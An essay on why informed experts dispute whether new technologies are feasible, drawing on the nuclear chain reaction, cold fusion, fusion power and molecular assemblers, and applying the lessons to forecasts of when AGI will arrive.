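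In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky writes that Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Subtracting to get the 90% is fair, because a chain reaction needs neutrons. But Yudkowsky mentions the three years without mentioning that the key experiment had not yet been done, which makes the estimate sound like a considered verdict. Fermi was already preparing to test it and dropped it within weeks. Yudkowsky adds that a year later Fermi thought net power from fission would be fifty years off if it was possible at all, but says that he has lost the citation. This claim is hard to reconcile with Anderson's account of early 1940, in which Fermi went back to work on the chain reaction with enthusiasm.

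Another version, *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The only date in it is September 1933, and it mentions neither fission nor the question about neutrons. A reader would think Fermi was dismissing Szilard's idea when it was new, and could not tell what had a ten per cent chance of happening. It also claims that Fermi remained a sceptic almost until the first pile ran. But Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi at Columbia, remembered Fermi urging him in 1939 to stick with natural uranium because "We'll be the first to make the chain reaction." *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) notes that Fermi's doubts about a bomb lasted longer, and the retelling may have confused them with doubts about a chain reaction.

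People still argue about whether Fermi's estimate of ten per cent was reasonable. Yudkowsky, in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, uses the episode as an example of someone underestimating the chance of an enormous effect. Fermi's defenders reply, as Anderson did, that nothing then known guaranteed that fission would release neutrons. Szilard's hopes for beryllium and indium had already failed. The survival of old rocks, which had reassured Rutherford, also seemed to count against a chain reaction. When a colleague suggested one to Frisch, he concluded that fission could not release enough neutrons, because otherwise deposits of uranium ore would not exist.

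The critics have good replies. Ore in the ground shows only that uranium does not sustain a reaction in that form, and engineers can purify it and arrange it differently. Lack of proof does not make an effect improbable. The neutron surplus was also a positive argument, and Fermi understood it well enough to have raised the possibility in Washington. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* goes further and dismisses the defences partly because they support a conclusion that turned out to be false. That objection depends on hindsight, since good reasoning from incomplete evidence sometimes leads to a false conclusion, and events that a good forecaster gives a ten per cent chance should happen one time in ten. Still, ten per cent looks too low if Fermi meant the chance that any neutrons would be emitted. It is easier to defend as the chance of a working chain reaction, which also needed several other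 things to go right.

### The first answer, and the next question

To test whether uranium fission releases neutrons, Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent a gram of radium and had a block of beryllium sent from Oxford. Radium inside the block gave off gamma rays, which knocked slow neutrons out of the beryllium. A detector could distinguish these slow neutrons by their energy from any fast neutrons released when they split uranium. On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn ran the experiment at Columbia and saw the fast neutrons in one afternoon.

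Fermi and Anderson were running a different experiment in the same building. Their source gave off fast neutrons, and Szilard pointed out that these might be knocking extra neutrons out of the uranium without splitting it. Fermi didn't think this was a serious problem, but he repeated the work with Szilard's source and still found that uranium released more neutrons than it absorbed. A team in Paris under Frédéric Joliot-Curie got a similar result and published first. About a month after the conversation with Rabi, the physicists who had disagreed about the neutrons had settled that part of the dispute by measuring them.

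Whether a chain reaction would keep going was a separate question. It depends on the multiplication factor, k, which is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Starting with N neutrons, after n generations there are

N × k<sup>n</sup>

A two per cent difference in k, from 0.99 to 1.01, decides whether a chain reaction dies out or grows. If k is 0.99, only 37% of the neutrons are left after 100 generations, because 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37, and about 4 in every 100,000 are left after 1,000. If k is 1.01, the number of neutrons grows 2.7-fold after 100 generations and about 21,000-fold after 1,000.

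Physicists could not measure the quantities that determine k nearly that precisely. Suppose each fission releases 2.5 neutrons, which is about the correct average, and 40% of them cause another fission. Then k = 2.5 × 0.40 = 1. If the share is 41%, k is 1.025 and the reaction grows, and if it is 39%, k is 0.975 and the reaction dies out. But in the spring of 1939, estimates of the number of neutrons per fission ranged from 2 to 3.5, which at the same 40% would put k anywhere from 0.8 to 1.4. Physicists could therefore agree on the whole theory and still disagree about whether a chain reaction was possible.

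The threshold also makes small trials misleading. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* points out that a uranium pile with k above 1 does not behave like a slightly bigger version of the piles below 1. Its activity keeps climbing until something stops it. A physicist who extrapolated from the smaller piles' output without the theory would not have expected this.

### What other physicists expected

Physicists discussed nuclear energy and bombs openly in 1939. Badash and colleagues searched letters, notebooks and newspapers from that year, and found that most physicists who discussed a bomb thought it was conceivable but a long way off, and that the next generation would build it if anyone did. In February, Lawrence wrote to colleagues that useful nuclear energy might not be so distant after all, and Oppenheimer speculated that a ten-centimetre cube of a uranium compound might blow itself up. Physicists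 at the American Physical Society's meeting in April seem to have agreed that fission could not blow up the world, but they disagreed about whether a bomb was practical.

Bohr had worked out in February that slow neutrons split mainly uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest because the two forms are chemically almost identical. In April he told colleagues at Princeton that a bomb was out of the question, because it would take the entire efforts of a country to make one. This objection was about the size of the effort, so a physics experiment could not have answered it. The United States eventually spent two billion dollars on its bomb project, so Bohr was roughly right about the effort required but wrong to assume that no country would make it.

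In Britain, George Thomson thought a power source had an even chance of working and an explosive was far less likely. Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, did not believe anyone could make a bomb. Rudolf Peierls hesitated to publish a paper on critical mass that summer, but went ahead because he had become convinced that ordinary uranium was very unlikely to sustain a chain reaction. He changed his mind about the bomb in the spring of 1940, when he and Frisch calculated that it would need only a few kilograms of pure uranium-235, rather than the tons estimated earlier. Nobody had demonstrated anything new in the meantime. The calculation revived the British project, which had been close to ending, and later encouraged the American one.

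### Water or graphite

Fermi meant to use natural uranium, which avoided the need to separate isotopes but left very little margin for losing neutrons. Fission releases fast neutrons, which are much more likely to split uranium-235 once they have slowed down. Physicists slow them by surrounding the uranium with a moderator, a material whose light atoms take energy from the neutrons in collisions. The moderator also absorbs some neutrons, and uranium-238, the common isotope, captures others as they slow through certain intermediate energies. A good moderator has to get neutrons past those energies quickly and absorb few itself.

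Water was the obvious choice for slowing neutrons, since hydrogen slows them better than anything else. In the spring of 1939 Fermi, Szilard and Anderson packed uranium oxide into long tin cans and tested it with water. The uranium again released more neutrons than it absorbed, and they were inclined to conclude that uranium and water would sustain a chain reaction. Szilard recalled that they changed their minds when George Placzek, a physicist at Cornell, visited and told them that hydrogen absorbed too many neutrons. Using less water would not help, because the neutrons would then slow down less effectively and the uranium would capture too many of them.

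Placzek was right that ordinary water doesn't work with natural uranium. Reactors that use ordinary water today need uranium with extra uranium-235. He suggested helium instead, which Fermi found so impractical that he joked about it. Szilard took Placzek's objection to water more seriously and began to calculate how graphite, a form of carbon, would perform. Carbon slows neutrons less well than hydrogen but absorbs far fewer. On 8 July he wrote to Fermi proposing a large experiment without delay. He had no good measurement of how many neutrons graphite absorbed, and Anderson called the proposal a gamble.

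Early in 1940, after the government paid for a ton and a half of graphite, Fermi and Anderson measured how readily it absorbed neutrons. They stacked the bricks into a pile, put a neutron source inside, and slid in pieces of rhodium foil, which neutrons make radioactive. Half of that radioactivity disappears in 44 seconds, so after each one-minute exposure Fermi ran down the hall with the foil to the counter in his office. The results showed that graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be worth using, but that a chain reaction in natural uranium would need very pure materials and a very large structure.

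In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite too, and early in 1941 he reported that it absorbed too many neutrons. Most accounts attribute the result to impurities in his samples, especially boron, which absorbs slow neutrons so strongly that about five boron atoms per million carbon atoms double the absorption. The German physicist Wilhelm Hanle suspected impurities at the time, but historians disagree over whether the authorities overlooked his work or decided that pure enough graphite would cost too much. The Columbia group had not published its result, so Bothe had no other figure to compare with his. The German project chose heavy water as its moderator, could never get enough of it, and did not achieve a chain reaction.

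Bothe was a first-rate experimenter, and his conclusion followed from his data. The Americans also had trouble with impurities, but Szilard had been pressing manufacturers for the purest graphite they could supply. The two projects reached opposite conclusions about the same method partly because of a contaminant that made up a few millionths of the material.

### The Chicago pile

Fermi found a way to measure k without building a full-sized pile. He stacked uranium and graphite in a tall column, put a neutron source near the bottom, and measured how quickly the number of neutrons fell with height. He calculated how much of the fall was due to neutrons leaking out of the sides, and used the rest to work out what k would be in a structure so large that leakage did not matter. In September 1941 his group built a column eight feet square and eleven feet high and got k = 0.87.

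At that value, fewer than one neutron in a million would be left after 100 generations, and a larger pile of the same materials would not have helped. Fermi's group knew where many of the neutrons were going and thought that purer materials, denser uranium and a better arrangement would probably raise k above 1, though a sceptic could have called the result a refutation. On 6 December, little more than two months later, the American committee in charge of war research announced an all-out effort, before anybody had shown that a chain reaction would work.

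The project moved to the University of Chicago in 1942. Between mid-September and mid-November, two teams under Anderson and Zinn built and measured sixteen more test columns to settle the design. On 16 November they began building the real pile in a squash court under the football stands. They laid graphite bricks and lumps of uranium in layers, with removable cadmium strips to absorb neutrons until the teams were ready to start the chain reaction. From the fifteenth layer on, they counted neutrons at the end of every shift, and Fermi used the counts to predict how large the pile would have to be.

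Anderson's shift finished the fifty-seventh layer on the night of 1 December. He took out all but one of the cadmium strips, and the count showed that removing the last one would start the reaction. Fermi had foreseen the temptation and made him promise to lock the strips back in and go to bed. On 2 December, Fermi had the last strip drawn out in stages, predicting the new count before each stage with a pocket slide rule. After the final stage, the counter's clicks merged into a roar and the chart recorder's pen kept climbing. Fermi announced that the pile had gone critical, let it run for several minutes, and shut it down.

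Forty-two people were there, and probably few of them were surprised. The most important exception was Crawford Greenewalt of the du Pont company. His firm was deciding whether to build reactors to make plutonium for bombs, and what he saw persuaded him that it should. Most of the others had already changed their minds in steps, about the neutrons in March 1939, about graphite in 1940, and about the design during 1942. The first premise of the historical argument therefore holds only in a weak form among these insiders. They disputed the feasibility of a chain reaction for years, but had largely settled it by measurement before the demonstration.

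The pile was also secret, so it did not count as a demonstration in the sense used here until the summer of 1945. Until then, outsiders could judge only from the physics published in 1939 and 1940. In August 1945 the British were holding ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, when news came that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. Werner Heisenberg, a former leader of the German uranium project, at first refused to believe it.

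## Cases in which the doubters were right

The disputes over flight and the nuclear chain reaction both ended with a working machine. The argument's second premise is that these two cases are representative of major technologies. To test that premise, we also need to look at disputes that the enthusiasts lost and at some that are still unresolved.

### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 two chemists, Stanley Pons of the University of Utah and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton, told a press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion on a laboratory bench. Fusion joins light nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. Nuclei repel each other, so physicists normally heat them to millions of degrees to make them fuse. Pons and Fleischmann had used a battery, a palladium electrode and a jar of heavy water. Palladium absorbs hydrogen, and the hydrogen in heavy water is deuterium,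 which has one neutron. According to Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019), they reported surplus heat, neutrons and tritium (hydrogen with two neutrons), and said that the cause had to be nuclear.

The cold fusion apparatus was so simple that scientists around the world tried to copy it within hours. The US energy secretary asked for a review. The final report, the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), lists three known ways that two deuterium nuclei can fuse.

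| Products | Energy released (million electron volts) | Reactions per second needed for 1 watt |
|---|---|---|
| Helium-3 and a neutron | 3.27 | 1.90 trillion |
| Tritium and a proton | 4.03 | 1.54 trillion |
| Helium-4 and a gamma ray | 23.85 | 0.26 trillion |

The reactions that make neutrons and tritium are about equally common, and the one that makes helium-4 is very rare. The largest reported heat outputs were around one watt. A cell producing that much heat by fusion should also make more than a trillion atoms of tritium or helium every second, and nearly a trillion neutrons, enough to endanger anyone in the room. The number of neutrons Pons and Fleischmann claimed was a billion times too small.

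Some supporters suggested that the metal absorbed the energy directly as vibrations, so that no fast particles came out. The panel answered that this would not explain the missing helium and tritium. Several laboratories had examined used electrodes for helium, and none had reported any. The panel also found no sign that palladium squeezes deuterium nuclei together. The nuclei are no closer to each other in the metal than in an ordinary deuterium molecule.

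Most attempts to repeat the Utah cold fusion experiment failed. Physics Today reported in December 1989 that Livermore, Los Alamos, MIT, Caltech and hundreds of other places had tried without success. In a June summary of laboratory results, the Energy Research Advisory Board (1989) noted that Sandia National Laboratories had run cells of the Utah type for up to 45 days and found no heat, tritium or neutrons. Sandia recorded some neutron bursts in related experiments, but these were false positives. By July, less than four months after the press conference, the board's panel had drafted its conclusion that the evidence was "not persuasive" (Los Angeles Times, *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*).

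The panel did not claim to have disproved cold fusion. Even its strongest supporters admitted that the experiments worked only some of the time, for unknown reasons, so they could dismiss any failure as a cell that had not worked. This resembles Collins's experimenter's regress. But the panel had an objection that avoided this problem because it applied to the apparent successes. Even the cells that seemed to produce heat did not produce the tritium, helium or neutrons that should have come with it.

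The dispute has continued at a low level ever since. When the US Department of Energy reviewed the subject again in 2004, its 18 reviewers were split on whether the evidence for excess heat was compelling, but the outcome was much the same as in 1989, according to Physics Today's *Cold fusion gets chilly encore*. In 2015 Google began funding about 30 researchers to look again, at a cost of $10 million, and they published their results in 2019. To check an Italian claim about hot metal powders, they tested 420 samples of nickel powder in hydrogen and found no excess heat. They also repeated a Los Alamos experiment for weeks at a time and found no extra tritium.

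The team could do little to test one of the supporters' main claims, that fusion starts only when palladium holds at least 0.875 deuterium atoms per metal atom. Palladium normally takes up about 0.7, and the researchers passed the threshold only twice in several dozen attempts. According to Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?*, they wrote that continued scepticism was justified but that nobody could rule the effect out without more work. The Breakthrough Institute's *Fusion Runs Hot and Cold* goes further, arguing that academics have been wrong about the subject for more than three decades.

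After 37 years without a cold fusion cell that anyone can reliably reproduce, the doubters seem to have been right. They also had a better argument than Newcomb had against heavier-than-air flight. They calculated what a particular device should have been producing and checked for it, while he tried to calculate what every future design would be unable to do.

### Fusion power

Hot fusion is different because nobody doubts the physics. The sun runs on fusion, and in 1952 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb. People have disputed whether engineers can control the reaction, what fusion power will cost and when it will arrive.

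In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that scientists would find a way to release fusion energy under control within two decades. In January 1958 British scientists announced that ZETA, a ring-shaped machine at Harwell, had produced neutrons. John Cockcroft, who had split lithium nuclei in 1932 and now ran the laboratory, told reporters he was 90% certain that the neutrons came from nuclei fusing because the gas was hot. By May his laboratory had withdrawn the claim. Most of the neutrons came from a few nuclei accelerated by electric fields in the unstable gas, a process that offered no route to a power plant.

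More than sixty years later, on 5 December 2022, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California got more energy out of a fusion target than its laser had put in. NIF's laser heats the inside of a small metal cylinder, which gives off X-rays that compress a capsule of hydrogen fuel. According to Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone*, the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules to the cylinder and the fuel released about 3.15. This was the first time this had happened in nearly 70 years of research, and it came thirteen years after the $3.5 billion facility was completed.

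How large the gain was depends on what one divides by:

3.15 ÷ 2.05 ≈ 1.5 (fusion energy compared with laser energy)

3.15 ÷ 300 ≈ 0.01 (fusion energy compared with the electricity drawn)

According to the American Institute of Physics, each NIF shot takes 300 megajoules of electricity. A power plant would also lose energy turning heat into electricity. If it converted 40% of the heat, each shot would have to release 750 megajoules just to recharge NIF's laser, or about 240 times what the 2022 shot released. A more efficient laser that turned a tenth of its electricity into light would need only about 20 megajoules a shot. The fuel would then have to release about 51 megajoules, or 16 times as much as in 2022. The plant would also have to fire several times a second, with a new target each time.

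The laboratory's own director, Kim Budil, told reporters that nobody was going to plug NIF into the grid. Scientific American's *Nuclear Fusion Lab Achieves ‘Ignition’* also quotes an outside specialist, Tony Roulstone, who thought the result was still far from the energy gain needed to generate electricity.

Most of the private money is going into other designs. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a Massachusetts company, is building SPARC, a tokamak, which holds the hot fuel in a ring-shaped magnetic field. In *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post on the company's blog, Shankland (2026) expects SPARC to be the second machine to reach net fusion energy, which the company defines as a Q (fusion power divided by the heating power that goes into the fuel) greater than 1. Like NIF's headline figure, this measure leaves out most of the electricity the site uses.

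No fusion plant has yet supplied a grid. In the Los Angeles Times' *The 'Power Move'* (2026), a promotional article, the marketing chief of Commonwealth Fusion Systems rejected the old joke that fusion is always 30 years away and said, "It's actually two years away." He was talking about switching on SPARC, the company's demonstration machine, in 2027, whereas the joke is about power stations. The company plans to build its first power station, a 400-megawatt plant in Virginia, in the 2030s, and Google has agreed to buy half the electricity. POWER's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* reports that SPARC was about 80% complete in July 2026 and that the chief executive had no news on the completion date. Investors evidently think the plant has a chance, since the company has raised $4 billion, about 30% of all the capital raised by the fusion industry. The latest billion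 was the largest funding round for any fusion company since its own in 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026).

Whether the doubters were right about fusion depends on what they doubted. Anyone who said in 1955 that there would be no fusion power within twenty years was right, and the same prediction would have been right in 1975 and 1995. The claim that no laboratory could get more energy from a target than it put into it was disproved in 2022. Whether anyone can generate electricity from fusion at a price people will pay is still open. The insiders were too optimistic, expecting fusion power in twenty years when it was more than seventy away, whereas Wilbur Wright had been too pessimistic about flight, which he thought was fifty years away when it was two.

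### Molecular assemblers

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described assemblers, machines too small to see, which would build things by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right place to bond. Enough of them could make almost anything with atomic precision, including more assemblers. Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, wrote in 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world", a line that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls a classic.

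Smalley argued that to control a reaction, a machine would have to hold every atom near the place where the bond forms. There would be no room for that many fingers, because the fingers are made of atoms too. He called this the fat fingers problem. His second objection, the sticky fingers problem, was that an atom would bond to the finger holding it and could not be released. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* replies that these are objections to building molecules mechanically, not to self-replication.

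*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains four letters between the two men. Drexler began by accusing Smalley of attacking a straw man. He said he had never proposed fingers that handle single atoms, and that his machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together. He argued that assemblers didn't need such fingers, because enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that assemble proteins) do precise chemistry without them.

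Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he objected that every known enzyme works in water, and nothing made in water can include materials that water would spoil. Living things cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon, for example. Drexler's machines could therefore make little beyond what biology already makes if they worked in water. If they worked without it, they would depend on a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries, and Smalley asked Drexler to describe it.

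Drexler answered that he meant a factory, not a cell. Conveyors would bring the molecules together, and computers would control where they met. In ordinary chemistry molecules collide at random, so a chemist has to choose ones that react only in the right place. A machine that controls where they meet prevents most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart. He claimed that well-chosen reactions could run a million times a second as reliably as a computer's switches, and referred Smalley to the calculations in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). He did not think anyone could build such a factory directly. Chemists would first make simple molecular machines in solution, then use those to make better ones.

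In the last letter, Smalley narrowed his case. He wrote that pushing two molecules together would make them react, but usually not in the way you wanted. Many atoms shift at once during a reaction, and a robot arm that can move in only a few directions cannot steer them all. Steering them takes a large, carefully shaped group of other atoms around the reaction, such as an enzyme. He suspected that very few reactions would work reliably without one.

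The dispute depends on a question of fact that neither man could settle by argument. Drexler needed a long list of reliable reactions, and Smalley said there were few. In 2004 Drexler wrote that no scientist had been willing to endorse Smalley's claim that controlled synthesis needs water, according to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*. Smalley seems to have been wrong about water, since chemists carry out many reactions in other liquids or in none. The New Atlantis (2004) went further and said that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler since 1992. But the lack of a refutation doesn't show that a design works. In 2006 the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such systems could carry out, how fast, or with how many errors, and it recommended funding experiments.

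Since Smalley's death in 2005, researchers have used the tips of scanning microscopes to make and break individual bonds, so at least some of the reactions are possible, but nobody has come close to building an assembler. We would expect that whether Smalley or Drexler was right, because Drexler said that building one would take a large, coordinated engineering effort, and nobody has made that effort. A nuclear chain reaction was also uncertain in early 1939, but Szilard could test the crucial step in an afternoon with a borrowed $2,000, whereas no experiment of that size would settle whether assemblers are possible.

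### Which disputes people remember

In his first letter, Drexler compared his theoretical work to physicists' calculations of chain reactions before the Manhattan Project. He also cited Smalley's own remark against him: that a scientist who calls something impossible is probably wrong. The remark sounds plausible because scientists who were wrong in this way are far better known than sceptics who were right about machines that nobody ever built.

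Suppose informed people have disputed the feasibility of 100 technologies, and 10 of them eventually worked. We remember nine of the 10 successes, since they became part of everyday life or made somebody famous. We also remember nine of the 90 failures, perhaps because they were scandals, like cold fusion. Half of the 18 cases we remember are therefore successes, although the true rate is 10%.

The rule from the first section gives the same answer. The odds of success among all 100 technologies are 1:9. We are nine times as likely to remember a success as a failure (90% against 10%), so the odds among the cases we remember are 1:1. If we remembered half of the failures instead, we would remember 45 failures and nine successes, and the success rate would appear to be only 17%. We could correct for this selection effect if we knew how many failures we had forgotten, but nobody has a list of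 them.

The same problem affects more careful surveys. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) covers many more advances than flight and fission. In nearly every case Korzekwa examined closely, experts disagreed about which methods would work until one did. The engineers who laid the first transatlantic telegraph cable disagreed about how signals travel along a very long wire, and the cable failed after three weeks. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work. Some Manhattan Project scientists expected the bomb to fail entirely. If AI follows the same patterns, Korzekwa wrote, people in the field will probably still be disputing the feasibility of transformative systems when someone demonstrates one. But he thought AI was unlikely to be a typical case, and he did not give his views on how it would differ.

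He also acknowledged that he had not checked the patterns rigorously, and he estimated a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the four was mostly wrong. His examples came mainly from a list of suggested technological leaps, which favoured advances that are easy to measure. His sample also excluded failures, because he studied only advances that had happened.

People who expect dispute about AI can reasonably reply that their claim is about successful technologies, which they say go through a period of dispute. To test that, we only need to look at the successes. In the example, all ten successes were disputed, and that would still be true if there were 900 failures instead of 90. Cold fusion, which was disputed and never worked, does not count against the claim.

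Before discounting the doubters, we need to know how often disputed technologies work, counting failures as well as successes. Someone who relied on memory might give a disputed technology an even chance when the real chance was one in ten. If nearly every successful technology was disputed first, dispute is only weak evidence of impossibility. But weak evidence barely changes the odds, so if most ambitious proposals fail, the odds remain low despite mistakes by doubters such as Lord Kelvin, who was wrong about flying machines.

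The reply also has a gap, because it depends on the successes we remember being typical of all successes, and people may well forget the ones that nobody argued about. Suppose another 30 technologies worked without anyone having seriously doubted them, and we remember only three of those. Nine of the 12 successes we remember would then have been disputed, or 75%, but among all successes the share would be 10 out of 40, or 25%.

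### Technologies that arrived with little dispute

Korzekwa himself gives one example. The teams competing to make the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919 do not seem to have disagreed about anything major. The winners, John Alcock and Arthur Brown, flew a modified wartime bomber. Everyone already knew that aeroplanes could fly, so the question was whether one could carry enough fuel and keep running long enough to make the crossing.

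He also excludes most record-breaking ships and buildings from his survey, on the grounds that they required money and the desire to build them, but no great change in methods or materials. That is a reasonable way to define a technological advance, but it removes many of the cases where we would expect the least dispute. His pattern may therefore hold partly because of how he chose his cases.

The Moon landing is a more impressive candidate. Few informed people thought a landing was impossible when President Kennedy committed the United States to it in May 1961, eight years before anyone walked on the Moon. A Soviet probe had already hit the Moon, and Yuri Gagarin had just orbited the Earth. Critics did think the programme was a waste of money, and many people doubted that NASA could meet Kennedy's deadline of the end of the decade. NASA's engineers argued until the summer of 1962 over whether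 to fly straight to the surface or send down a small lander from lunar orbit. The astronomer Thomas Gold warned that a spacecraft might sink into deep dust, a worry that largely ended when an unmanned probe landed safely in 1966. By the definition in the first section, the landing is a counterexample to the idea that dispute over feasibility always lasts until the demonstration.

As with the Atlantic flight, smaller versions of the main parts needed for spaceflight already worked. Engineers knew the laws that govern orbits and could calculate how much fuel they needed. They could list most of what was missing and test it piece by piece, and a government was willing to pay. None of this was true of cold fusion, and Drexler could claim only some of it for molecular assemblers.

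The Moon landing looks undisputed partly because the argument over spaceflight had taken place earlier. In 1920 a New York Times editorial mocked the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard for supposing that a rocket could work in a vacuum, and in 1956, a year before the first satellite, Britain's new Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, dismissed talk of space travel as "utter bilge". Spaceflight as a whole therefore fits the pattern of dispute until demonstration, although the Moon landing counted separately does not. If transformative AI turns out to be an enlarged version of existing systems, the Moon landing may be a better guide than the laser, and informed people might agree that it is feasible years before it arrives. But part of the current dispute is whether enlarging those systems will be enough.

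## Why informed researchers disagree before a demonstration

Unlike the engineers who planned the Moon landing, people who argue over whether a technology is feasible usually can't list most of what is still needed. The third premise of the historical argument is that these disputes have general causes, not ones specific to aircraft or uranium. Writers on the subject have proposed at least six such causes. A cause supports the premise if it would affect almost any field attempting something new. It supports the argument's conclusion only if it also tends to last until the demonstration.

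### Uneven knowledge

A new machine arrives when the best-informed group works out how to build it, so progress depends, as Yudkowsky wrote in a 2017 essay, on peak knowledge rather than average knowledge. Most researchers judge by what they know themselves, so they tend to think the machine is further away than it is. On 1 December 1942, the day before the first nuclear reactor ran in Chicago, a physicist outside the project had little to go on except papers from 1939 and 1940. The Wrights' rivals in Paris had only letters and second-hand reports until 1908, when Wilbur Wright first flew in France.

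AI companies also keep relevant information secret. Sarma and colleagues point out that the best data on how much AI research is already automated, such as logs of code changes and internal productivity figures, belongs to the companies. Outsiders rely mostly on reports from the companies' own researchers, who have a reason to emphasise AI's contribution. The companies may also have more efficient algorithms than those they have published.

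Sarah Constantin, who was then working on applications of machine learning, replied to Yudkowsky that a hidden lead is always possible, but not necessarily likely. When new papers from the leading conferences surprised her, about half the time she had not known that anyone could do what they described, and half the time she had assumed that somebody already could. She argued that she would not expect this pattern if secret research were far ahead of published research, unless the people keeping the secrets were far more strategic than people usually are. This rough test works best for companies that publish some of their work, and would have missed a project that published nothing, like the one in Chicago.

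Secrecy is common and can last until the demonstration or beyond, but it explains only the doubts of outsiders. Fermi and Szilard worked in the same building and read the same papers, and they still disagreed about how likely a nuclear chain reaction was.

### Judging difficulty by today's tools

Researchers at the front of a field mostly work on problems that are barely solvable, because students can do the easier ones and nobody can do the harder ones. Their work therefore feels difficult however fast the field moves. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter to fill in N in this sentence: one computer science graduate can now do in a week anything that the whole research community could do with neural networks N years ago. The most common answer was five. If that was about right, one graduate could have done in a week in 2022 what took a leading laboratory months in 2017. The laboratory's staff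 would still have found their work hard, because they would have moved on to harder problems.

Rutherford judged atomic energy partly in this way. He was right that firing protons at nuclei could not pay, but neutrons offered another way.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects similar arguments about AI. Some sceptics say that nobody can see how to get from current systems to AGI. Others say that future systems will be so unlike present ones that working on AGI now is pointless. The computer scientist Michael Littman compared designing safety mechanisms for AGI to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. The paper argues against these sceptics, so it may not include the most careful versions of their arguments. But the arguments share a pattern, in which someone looks for a way to build AGI with present methods, fails to find one, and concludes that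 AGI is far away.

People can also misjudge how much their present tools help them. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. They were 19% slower with the tools but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools have improved since then, so the 19% figure may be out of date. The gap between the programmers' impression and the measured result is a better reason for caution, because researchers often rely on the same kind of impression when they say how hard AGI will be to build.

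This explanation applies to bad ideas as well as good ones. Better tools help only if the goal is possible. Google's researchers had better instruments thirty years after Pons and Fleischmann and still found no cold fusion. The prospect of better tools weakens one argument for a late date, but it isn't a reason to expect an early one.

### An unknown number of missing steps

Suppose a research group rolls a twenty-sided die once a year, and its machine works when the die comes up 1. The group always has to make at least one roll, and 19 times in 20 it is then back where it started. If E is the expected number of rolls:

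E = 1 + (19/20) × E, so E = 20

Suppose someone rolls a twenty-sided die once a year until it comes up 1. The expected wait is twenty years, counting the successful roll, and it stays at twenty however many rolls have failed. A forecaster who knows the die will therefore predict twenty years every year, and in the final year the forecast will be nineteen years too long, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasters have tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they made their forecasts, though the dataset is small. This is usually taken for a bias, and it may be one, but sound forecasts about the die would follow the same pattern.

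With an expected wait of twenty years, the chance of success is 5% on the next roll, 23% within five, and just over 50% within fourteen. Someone who hears only "twenty years" may wrongly conclude that nothing will happen for the first ten.

The twenty-sided die shows why forecasts might not shorten as success approaches, but everyone who knows how many sides it has will give the same forecast. Researchers can disagree because they don't know how many sides their die has, or how many times they need to roll a 1. If each missing discovery takes twenty years on average, someone who thinks one is left expects to wait twenty years, while someone who thinks five are left expects to wait a hundred. After the next discovery, both know there is one fewer to make, but not how many remain. Yudkowsky expected this uncertainty to last almost until AGI arrives.

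It can also be hard to tell whether a success was a step towards AGI at all. Some people once thought that a computer would need something close to general intelligence to become world chess champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 using methods that worked for chess and little else, so people learned more about chess than about progress towards AGI. Yudkowsky argued that we should expect this, because the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. After any success, optimists and sceptics can disagree about whether AI has advanced or the task was easier than it looked. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo's methods were more general than Deep Blue's, but he acknowledged that a sceptic could say Go was also easier than it looked.

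Unlike rolls of a die, however, research attempts build on earlier ones. Fermi's group measured how close it was to a chain reaction and could see the gap closing. Even a failure that shows no progress is informative when nobody knows the odds. Suppose the die has either five sides or fifty, with equal probability. A roll fails 80% of the time with five sides and 98% of the time with fifty, so each failure multiplies the odds in favour of fifty by 0.98 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. After ten failures those odds are nearly 8 to 1, and the expected wait has risen from 27.5 more rolls to about 45. Repeated failure should therefore make us expect a longer wait. Anyone who has predicted since the 1950s that fusion power is twenty years away should have lengthened the estimate at some point, unless the work since then gave good reason not to.

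### Proving that something is impossible

One working machine proves that a thing can be done, but proving that it can't be done means ruling out every possible design, including the ones nobody has thought of. That takes a theorem or a law of nature. In 1882, Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is transcendental, which means that nobody can square the circle with a ruler and compasses. The law of conservation of energy likewise rules out perpetual motion machines.

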